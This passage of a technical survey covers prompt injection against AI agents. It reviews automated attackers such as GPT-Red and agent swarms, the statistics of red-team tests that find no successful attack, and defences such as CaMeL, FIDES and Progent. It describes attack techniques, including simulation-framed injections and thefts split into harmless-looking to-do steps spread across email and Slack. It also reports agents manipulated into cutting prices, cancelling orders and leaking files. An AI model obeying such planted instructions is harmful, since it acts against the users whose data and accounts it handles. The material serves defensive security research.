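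Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had already beaten. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* similarly found that injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

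A few attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

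Some of the transfer may be an artefact of the competition, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for the next, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model. Still, the asymmetry is large enough to matter to the email assistant's developer. Attacks borrowed from a weaker model will probably make the assistant look safer than it is. An attacker or tester who can't practise on the assistant itself should practise on the most resistant model available.

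### Automated attackers in 2026

Automated attackers improved a great deal in the year after *The Attacker Moves Second*. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an automated attacker of the same name through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opponents improve by competing. GPT-Red gets a reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders get better, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest reinforcement learning runs.

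GPT-Red can change only one tool result, such as a single web page in a list of search results, or a small set of unprotected files. It sees the user's latest message and can make a limited number of trial runs. After a trial, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, often including the token probabilities.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a test against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. Part of the gap may be due to the information GPT-Red gets from its trial runs, but the result reverses the 2025 finding that people were the stronger attackers.

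OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red used the strategy described earlier, practising on a simulation of the agent before attacking the live one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed against that model. This figure measures resistance only to the attacker that the model trained against. Sol did much worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, although that test uses indirect injections written by people and allows 15 attempts.

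*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DTAP-RED, which attacks agents in simulated versions of over 50 common products and environments, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. DTAP-RED can plant text in emails, web pages, tool descriptions, and skills like the one used against Cowork. It has up to ten rounds to improve each attack, and a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attack worked.

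Some of its attacks split the malicious task into steps that look harmless on their own. In one, an email adds an item to the user's to-do list to change the emergency contact, and a Slack message adds another to send a deposit to the emergency contact. When the agent follows a calendar note to work through the list, it pays the attacker. A filter that examines one message at a time is unlikely to catch this.

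Chen and colleagues optimised the attacks on one agent, for example one running GPT-5.1, and replayed them on others. The indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, 25.2% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 17.7% against GPT-5.5 in an agent framework called OpenClaw. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded less often in OpenClaw (35.6%) than in OpenAI's own framework (46.7%), so the software around the model mattered too. Ten rounds of optimisation against each agent separately would probably raise all these rates.

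The newest results come from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 agents, in eight teams of two, attacked one model. The agents could read each other's notes and see the best attacks so far, and together they had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Attacks transferred from the Gray Swan competition had succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

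The result depended on which model the attackers used. When they ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attackers, for 150 attempts, would have missed these failures. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each failed in 99 of the 100 scenarios.

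The attackers' goals were harmless, such as getting a tutoring assistant to record some health measurements. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source when it can't rely on recognising harm. They also point out that harmless steps can add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware. The 34% is not a rate of data theft, because models resist obviously harmful goals more often and Google's defences outside the model were switched off.

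### Is the attacker realistic?

A defender might reply that nobody faces an attacker with unlimited computing power, full knowledge of the defence and a copy to practise on. Every defence would fail against such an attacker, so the test would not help buyers choose between them.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computation it takes to break them. They accept that some security depends on the computation an attack needs, as in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone can perform. But they don't think a defence deserves credit on these grounds if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

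Their data support this answer better than the argument does. On the AgentDojo tasks where the search attacks succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for every combination of model and defence. An attacker with a modest budget could make that many queries.

For more resistant models, the number of attempts matters much more. The success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% to 34% between 150 and 320 attempts. A company whose attackers could make only 20 attempts before someone noticed would want to know the rate at 20. Asking only whether a defence can be broken hides such differences, and a defence that raises the number of attempts needed from 20 to 300 may be well worth having.

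In *AutoDojo* (2026), the attacker does not know which defence the agent uses, if any, and must plant one injection that works for many different user requests. Someone who emails thousands of strangers is in a similar position. But not knowing the user's request may be only a small handicap. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, injections optimised across many tasks worked at least as well as those optimised for a single task, and CAISI measured its 81% on requests that the attackers had not used.

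Not knowing the model seems to be a larger handicap, because attacks transfer poorly from weak models to strong ones. This doesn't help the developer of an email assistant that anyone can buy, since the attacker can practise on the product. A company that built an assistant for its own staff might reasonably assume that attackers have less access, provided that it says so in the threat model and that outsiders can't rent the same underlying model.

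### What the report of a test should include

Kurakin and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.6 Flash include attack success rates of 99% and 7.5% (6 of 80 scenarios). The 99% rate comes from a test with the strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts, harmless goals and no defences outside the model. The 7.5% rate comes from a test with a weaker attacker, 25 attempts, AgentDojo's goals and the product's normal defences.

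The following table compares three of the tests described above.

| Test | Attacker's access | Budget | When the attack stopped | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Agent's outputs, plus the scores of any filter | 800 queries per task | At the limit, if nothing had worked | AgentDojo's malicious tasks |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Conversation, target action and agent's responses | About 272,000 attempts, spread unevenly | When the competition closed | Harmful actions, mostly concealed from the user |
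| Kurakin and colleagues, main test | Agent's response, but not its reasoning | 320 attempts per scenario | At the first success or the limit | Harmless but unrelated tool calls |

The budget should include everything that made the attack stronger: the number of queries, the attacking model, the hours people spent and any earlier attacks they started from. Practice runs should be counted separately from attempts on the real target, because a victim can detect only the latter. A curve of successes against attempts is more useful than a single total because readers can find the point that matches their own attackers' budget.

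Test attackers should have access to the model, the defence and the user's situation. Even small differences in access can affect the results. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker and could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which Argon resisted for 150 attempts fell from 100% to 92%.

The stopping rule affects how to interpret both successes and failures. If a program stopped at the first success, testers should rerun the attack and report how often it works. If people stopped because they were tired or their contract had ended, the report should say so.

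Reports of harm should describe what the attacker achieved. Testers should also check successful attacks by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an automated attacker can learn to satisfy the scoring program without defeating the defence. One of their attackers earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times so that the model echoed it, which revealed little about the defence.

For the email assistant, a report with invented results might read:

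> We tested release 4.2 with all filters on. The testers knew the system prompt and how the filters worked. They could see the assistant's replies and tool calls, but not its reasoning or users' requests. An attacking program had up to 300 practice attempts at each of 20 files and stopped at the first success. Two people then spent 40 hours on the files the program had failed to steal. We reran every successful attack email 50 times with new user requests. The testers stole four files, and the most reliable email worked in 31 of 50 reruns. Each success sent the full text of a contract to an outside address without alerting the user.

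## What a test with no successful attack shows

Suppose the testers in that invented report had stolen no files. This would not prove that the assistant is secure, because no number of failed attacks can prove that every attack would fail. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in 1969, when he remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. The result would still put an upper bound on how often attacks like the tested ones succeed, and if the testers were good at their job, it would make it less likely that an easily found attack exists.

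### The highest success rate that fits a zero

If each trial independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that *n* trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 10%, 100 trials would all fail with a probability of about 0.003%, so that result practically rules out a rate that high. A rate of 1% remains quite plausible, because all 100 trials would then fail with a probability of 37%.

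By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest *p* left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which rearranges to

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 trials, this upper bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 100 trials without a success give a bound of about 3%, and 1,000 trials give about 0.3%.

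The 5% convention makes this a 95% bound, so if a tester calculates such bounds for many systems, at least 95% of the bounds will be correct. The true rate may be far from the bound. An assistant that nobody can break will always pass all 100 trials, but one that fails 2% of the time will also pass them all about one time in eight.

Showing that attacks rarely succeed requires a very large test. The company in the earlier example could tolerate a success rate of at most 0.001% per attempt. To support that figure with failed attacks alone, its testers would need about 300,000 independent trials with no successes.

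The difference between one successful attack and none is also smaller than it looks. With auto mode on, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in one of 129 browser scenarios and against Opus 5 in none, which puts the upper bounds on their success rates at 3.6% and 2.3%. If the two models were equally vulnerable and only one attack succeeded, it would be against Opus 4.8 half the time, so this result is no reason to prefer Opus 5.

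### What counted as one trial

Two results with no successful attacks, both from Anthropic's system cards, attracted attention in 2026. One was the browser result behind The Decoder's headline about Opus 5. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded in 0% of 200 attempts. The formula gives an upper bound of 2.3% for the browser result, using 129 as the number of trials, and 1.5% for the coding result, using 200. Both bounds depend on what counted as one trial.

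Each trial in the browser test was a scenario in which the attacker had ten attempts, so the 2.3% is an upper bound on the share of such scenarios in which at least one attempt would succeed. Anthropic also found no successful attacks with extended thinking turned off, but it used the same 129 scenarios, so the two runs don't add up to 258 independent trials.

In the coding test, Anthropic gave the attacker 200 attempts at each goal and counted the goal as achieved if any of them worked, so the number of trials is the number of goals, not 200. The February card doesn't give that number, but the older models' rates within 200 attempts are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 goals, and Anthropic's later coding tests had 40 scenarios. Zero successes in 40 trials would give an upper bound of 7.2%, almost five times the 1.5% for zero in 200.

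| Result | What counts as a trial | Trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser with auto mode | A scenario with ten attempts | 129 | 2.3% |
| Opus 5, browser with auto mode | A single attempt | 1,290 | 0.23% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | A goal with 200 attempts | Probably 40 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | A single attempt | Probably 8,000 | 0.04% |

Bounds calculated per attempt are too optimistic because attempts at the same goal are correlated, and 200 rewordings may all fail for the same reason. Counting goals or scenarios is safer, although 40 variations on one theme would also count as fewer than 40 independent trials.

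### A zero against one attacker

The formula assumes that test attacks and future attacks are random draws from the same fixed supply. This is reasonable for stale injections that arrive by accident, but an opponent can look for an attack outside the testers' supply. An assistant might block every email that one attacking program would write and still fail to block one in a style the program never uses.

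Anthropic's computer-use tests show that a stronger attacker can succeed where an earlier one failed completely. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, at first achieved none of its goals against Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, with 200 attempts at each goal. The other rates in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14 goals, which gives an upper bound of 19% on Shade's success rate. Anthropic then had Gray Swan supply a stronger version of Shade, which achieved 78.6% of the goals against each model, probably 11 of 14.

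The 19% was a valid bound for the original attacker, but it did not predict how well the next one would do. A developer who had quoted it as a limit on what attackers could achieve would have been wrong by a factor of four, although Anthropic expects lower rates in real deployments.

In Anthropic's September browser test, no attack got past auto mode in 110 scenarios on either Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, which gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the attack success rate. But Anthropic had generated the attacks by testing against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them on the newer models. Because attacks transfer poorly to stronger models, this result is less reassuring than it would be if the attackers had been able to revise their attacks against Opus 5 itself.

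Another September result with no successful attacks covers only part of a product. When the strongest version of Shade attacked Fable 5.1 in coding environments, it failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The formula would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the success rate. However, a filter against cyberattacks had diverted about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on those requests. The filter probably diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so those left for Fable 5.1 were not a random sample. Across all requests, the attack success rate was 56.87%, or 12.80% with Anthropic's probes switched on.

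### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Even if the attacks don't change, a product may process millions of times as much text in use as it did in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a larger scale from a small test that produced none.

Their method relies on the fact that some failed attacks come much closer to success than others. One email might have a one-in-a-billion chance of working and another a one-in-a-thousand chance, even if both fail when testers try them once. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. For one exact output, testers can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of that output, instead of running the model a billion times.

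The next step is to forecast elicitation probabilities with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The theory predicts a roughly straight line.
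4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

To illustrate what the line implies with invented numbers, suppose the best of 100 queries works one time in 100 million, and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the best of 10,000 will work one time in 100, and the best of 100,000 one time in ten. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, and so would get no warning of this increase.

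In the main experiment, a Claude model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested these requests on two Claude models from 2024 and on earlier versions of both that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

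The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of over 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the absolute error averaged less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of only the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

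Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting an answer as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best query would succeed more than half the time. It can also estimate the chance that at least one of many queries succeeds, which may be high even if no single query succeeds often.

This method is accurate enough for a developer to learn that a product with no failures in 1,000 tests is likely to fail among 100,000 similar requests. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold, used test queries from the same generator as the queries they were predicting, and did not study attackers who adapt. A new kind of attack, such as an injection that imitates the model's own reasoning, has its own distribution of elicitation probabilities, so a line fitted to ordinary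 supplier emails cannot predict the probabilities for its most effective examples.

A developer can instead use an optimising program to search directly for failures. According to Jones and colleagues, such a program may find failures too rare to occur in practice. It may also miss common ones because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on a mediocre attack. The email assistant's developer could use forecasting to estimate how many failures to expect in a year of untargeted mail, and adaptive attacks to estimate what a determined opponent could do.

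### Two defences with the same zero

A test can also show zero successful attacks for very different reasons. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared two sets of defences for a simple agent running on a DeepSeek model. One set worked outside the model. It blocked high-risk tool calls unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and it checked details such as the recipient against fixed rules. The other set consisted of a system prompt that told the model to ignore instructions in external content, and a filter that looked for suspicious keywords.

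The October 2026 study is small, and its single author built both the defences and the main test. That test had 20 legitimate scenarios and 30 malicious ones, each with 12 versions of the attack. A third of the attacks succeeded without any defence, and none succeeded against either set of defences. Treating the 30 malicious scenarios as independent trials gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the attack success rate for each set.

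But the agent completed all 20 legitimate scenarios with the outside checks and none with the prompt and filter.

Yin also recorded how often the model attempted the malicious action. With the outside checks in place, it did so in 49.7% of cases, or about 179 of 360, and the checks blocked every attempt. With the prompt and filter, the model called the malicious tool in 23.3% of cases, but no attack succeeded because it usually left out details such as the recipient.

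More attacks did not show which of the two explanations was right. Yin let an attacker revise each attack over seven rounds and tested each defence alone. The keyword filter eventually failed 83.3% of the time, but the confirmation check and the system prompt never failed. Yin expects a stronger attack to defeat the prompt, but several attempts to do so failed.

Knowing why no attack succeeded helps a developer judge whether that result will last. The confirmation check depends on a record that an email cannot alter, so the developer can reason about emails that nobody has tried, and the check should keep working if the model changes. A model's refusals don't justify comparable confidence about a new wording or a new model, so the developer has to test again.

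Yin's results on AgentDojo's banking tasks partly support this. Out of 576 attacks, 25 succeeded without a defence, 11 against the prompt-based set and 3 against the outside checks, so neither defence repeated its earlier result of zero successful attacks. All three attacks that got past the outside checks were password changes, which the rule missed because it checked for an unapproved recipient and a password change has no recipient. The difference between 11 and 3 could be due to chance, and the outside checks brought no clear improvement in AgentDojo's other three environments.

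The gap in usefulness did not carry over to the banking tasks either. Utility there was 87.7% with the prompt-based set and 79.7% with the outside checks, partly because the checks blocked payments to legitimate new recipients. The 20-to-0 result therefore shows that an agent can be useless even when no attack on it succeeds, but not that prompt-based defences usually make agents useless.

Yin also found a bug that did not show up in any of the attack success rates. The outside checks looked for a field called "recipient", but AgentDojo's email tool called it "recipients", so they never examined where an email was going. Anyone relying on the explanation for a zero success rate has to verify that the software works as described.

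The scoring can fail too. AgentDojo's scoring programs missed 11 malicious actions that Yin found by examining the tool calls, and a second reviewer confirmed all 11. If only a few attacks succeed in a test, errors like these could reduce the recorded count to zero.

### When a failed search is strong evidence

Hardly any trusted technology would meet a security standard that ignored failed attacks. Banks and governments encrypt data with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 2001. Nobody has proved AES secure, but people trust it largely because cryptographers have tried to break it for more than two decades and found no practical attack. A long, well-funded search that finds no successful attack on an email assistant is evidence of the same kind.

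The more likely a team was to find an existing attack, the stronger the evidence of security when it finds none. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a practical attack exists. If a team that would find such an attack 90% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 9%. If the team would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. Spending more money or hours on the test strengthens the evidence only if it makes the team more likely to succeed. A team that spends 3,000 hours rewording last year's attacks might still be unlikely to find a new one.

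Developers can partly measure how good a search is by planting a known weakness in a copy of the assistant and seeing whether the testers find it. They can also run the same attacks with the defence turned off, as Anthropic did in its July browser test. Without safeguards, attackers broke Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios and Mythos 5 in 71. Auto mode reduced both numbers to zero.

The result for Mythos 5 is better evidence that auto mode works, because in about 71 scenarios the attack would have succeeded without it. Counting only the scenarios in which the model needed help gives an upper bound on auto mode's failure rate of 4% from the Mythos 5 result and 24% from the Opus 5 result. These bounds are rough because a model may fail in different scenarios when testers repeat the test. Outside these results, one attack got past auto mode on Opus 4.8 in July, and another did in September after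 Fable 5's filter had diverted the task to Opus 4.8.

A search that finds no successful attack is stronger evidence of security if the testers knew the defence and could revise their attacks. It is also stronger if several teams used different methods, because repeated runs of one program miss the same kinds of attack. It also matters how close the failed attacks came to working. If the best of 1,000 attack emails had a one-in-a-billion chance of working, the developer has more reason for confidence than if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance. Readers need to know about every search, because a developer who hires five teams and publishes only the report of the one that found nothing has shown very little.

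AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack since then adds to the evidence that it is secure. But developers replace language models every few months, so a year of failed attacks on one model may reveal little about the next. In an application built on a language model, the evidence accumulates only for the parts that stay the same, such as a short piece of code that checks where an email is going.

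## Guarantees enforced outside the model

A fixed check on outgoing email still works when an attacker has complete control of the model's output. Several designs apply the same idea to an agent's other actions. They are built on the assumption that some email will eventually fool the model, and they limit the harm that can follow.

### Removing permissions

The simplest limit is least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that summarises mail doesn't need to delete files, so the developer shouldn't give it a tool that can. David C recommends a version of this principle for language models in which a model processing text from someone has its privileges reduced to that person's, an idea from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the user isn't allowed to open the user's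 files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it processes that email.

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. In his series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". The email assistant has all three, and removing any one would stop the theft of the contract. For example, to remove external communication, the developer could have the assistant write drafts for the user to send. The developer would also have to stop it from loading web addresses, which can carry stolen text too.

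Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison's series covered in November 2025, is slightly broader. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive data or systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. Including the ability to change things matters because an agent that cannot send anything might still delete every file on an attacker's orders.

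These rules are easy to check, but they exclude much of what people want from an email assistant. More elaborate designs also restrict what an agent can do, but less severely. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a paper whose designs all deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The best-known design, CaMeL, lets an agent keep all three abilities but controls how it combines them.

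### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which suggested splitting the assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes untrusted text, but has no tools. Its results go into named variables, so the privileged model can tell the software to display a summary without receiving the summary's text.

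In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) concedes that this design has a gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An injection in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan then runs unchanged and sends the document to the attacker.

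Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich closed this gap in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, would turn the request into a program roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_file("notes from the last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
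document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes the program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and stores them with tags. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL, these tags record where a value came from and who may read it.
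3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns a document name and an address. The program can insist on a format, such as a valid email address, but the model may still return the wrong one.
4. The interpreter copies the notes' tags to both answers, because both depend on the notes.
5. It fetches the document, whose tags list the people allowed to read it.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the sending tool. The policy is a short function that takes the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". It might allow the call only if the recipient may already read the document.
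7. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user.

If an attacker has put a false address in the notes, the policy catches it in step 6, because the attacker isn't on the document's list of readers. The theft described at the start of the report fails even earlier. The user in that example asked only for a summary of new mail, so the plan contains no call that opens a contract or sends an email, and the attacker's message can't add one.

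The split can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company hosting the planning model would then never receive the user's mail.

### What CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. The original evaluation counted two injections as successful, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, the agent made a payment that the user had told it to make according to a document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program mistook the quotation for a successful injection.

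Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models, with and without its policies enabled. They ran each of the 16 user tasks three times. The table leaves out attacked runs that did not finish.

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
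| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped all but five of 622 attacks without any policies. Adding the policies stopped the rest but reduced the remaining utility by almost half. These results understate the value of the policies because the attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the data passing through permitted calls, which only the policies protect.

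CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, measured it as significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter. Tallam and Miller estimate that it roughly doubles the number of model calls.

The drawbacks grow when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model cannot look at the screen, so it has to prepare for every likely pop-up and failed click. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

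### Information-flow control in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to some of what it finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It uses information-flow control, which means labelling data and restricting where labelled data can go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains the two usual kinds of label: integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret.

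FIDES combines labels when it combines data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Anything that depends on an untrusted email becomes untrusted too. Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two rules:

- Only a trusted decision may trigger a consequential action, such as a payment.
- Data may go only to people whom its label allows to read it.

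A planning model that has processed one stranger's email can no longer make trusted decisions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, but leaves trusted results visible. It can also reveal a small, controlled amount of untrusted information to the planner. Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar entry if any new email requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and can answer only "yes" or "no", and the planner receives that answer. An attacker can cause a false "yes" but can't use the answer to send the planner an instruction.

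Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The comparison agent had no hidden variables.

| Share of ordinary tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the basic agent without policies and none against FIDES with policies. AgentDojo's scoring had counted three against FIDES, which they rejected after inspection. Some of the successes they rejected across their tests were actions their policies allowed, such as Slack messages that contained no link and leaked nothing. OpenAI's o1, a stronger planning model, recovered some of the lost utility, raising the completion rate for travel tasks from 41%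 to 68%.

### Permissions that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without changing how it plans. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, when a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, the rules at first allow only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent mail and post the summary on Slack, so the agent then needs more tools.

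That model might itself fall for an injection, so Progent checks its proposals with a solver, a program that decides logical questions. Let C(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade. Any other change needs approval. When an injection in a later email tells the agent to forward the inbox, a fooled model may propose adding the email tool, but the solver recognises the proposal as an expansion.

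On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left utility roughly unchanged. In this test, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the first set of rules stayed fixed, and 0% when a person reviewed every set of rules.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and because its automatic updates rely on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver resolves the second objection only if someone rejects bad expansions, so the objection still applies when approval is automatic.

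| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent plans | Writes the whole plan before any untrusted text arrives | Plans step by step, with untrusted text hidden | Plans as usual |
| What the software checks | The plan, and the origin and permitted readers of each value | Whether the decision is trusted, and who may read the data | The tool's name and arguments |
| What the developer supplies | A policy for each tool and exact descriptions of its output | Labels for the data, and policies | General rules, if any, and a way to approve expansions |
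| Main cost | Tasks that need improvisation | Tasks that depend on untrusted text | Weaker protection for data |

Progent is the easiest to add because it sits between an existing agent and its tools. But it does not track how data moves, so a rule that lets the assistant send Alice any text also lets it send her the contents of any file it can open if it is tricked.

### What exactly is guaranteed

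CaMeL's guarantee is that, whatever text an attacker plants, the software performs only actions that the plan contains and the policy allows. In the earlier notation, this is a universal statement with ε at 0, because the check doesn't depend on whether the model resists. However, it limits the probability of violating the policy, which is not always the same as the probability of harm. It also rests on assumptions:

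- The user's request is honest. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker can trick users into pasting in a malicious request.
- The policy expresses the property that the developer wants.
- The labels correctly describe where data came from and who may read it.
- The interpreter applies the labels and policies correctly.
- Every action with an outside effect goes through the check.

Labels were easier to get right in the FIDES evaluation than they would be in a real product. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the enforcement without interference from labeling mistakes, but the email assistant's developer has no list of future attacks and might wrongly trust a field such as the names of attached files.

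Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret, even though the flag now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then leak this by sending an email only if the flag is still set. They also found that CaMeL reruns failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Whether the policy blocked a run reveals one bit, and enough reruns could reveal a whole secret. These errors break the guarantee as stated, although exploiting them should require a program that happens to contain the right pattern, since an attacker who controls only an email can't write the program.

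Garby and colleagues designed a language called LLMbda and proved, with a computer-checked proof, that its interpreter prevents secret inputs from affecting what an outsider can observe, except by affecting whether the program finishes. FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, guarantees less. It prevents direct flows of secret data, but an observer may learn something about that data from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because they thought the stronger one would block too many useful actions.

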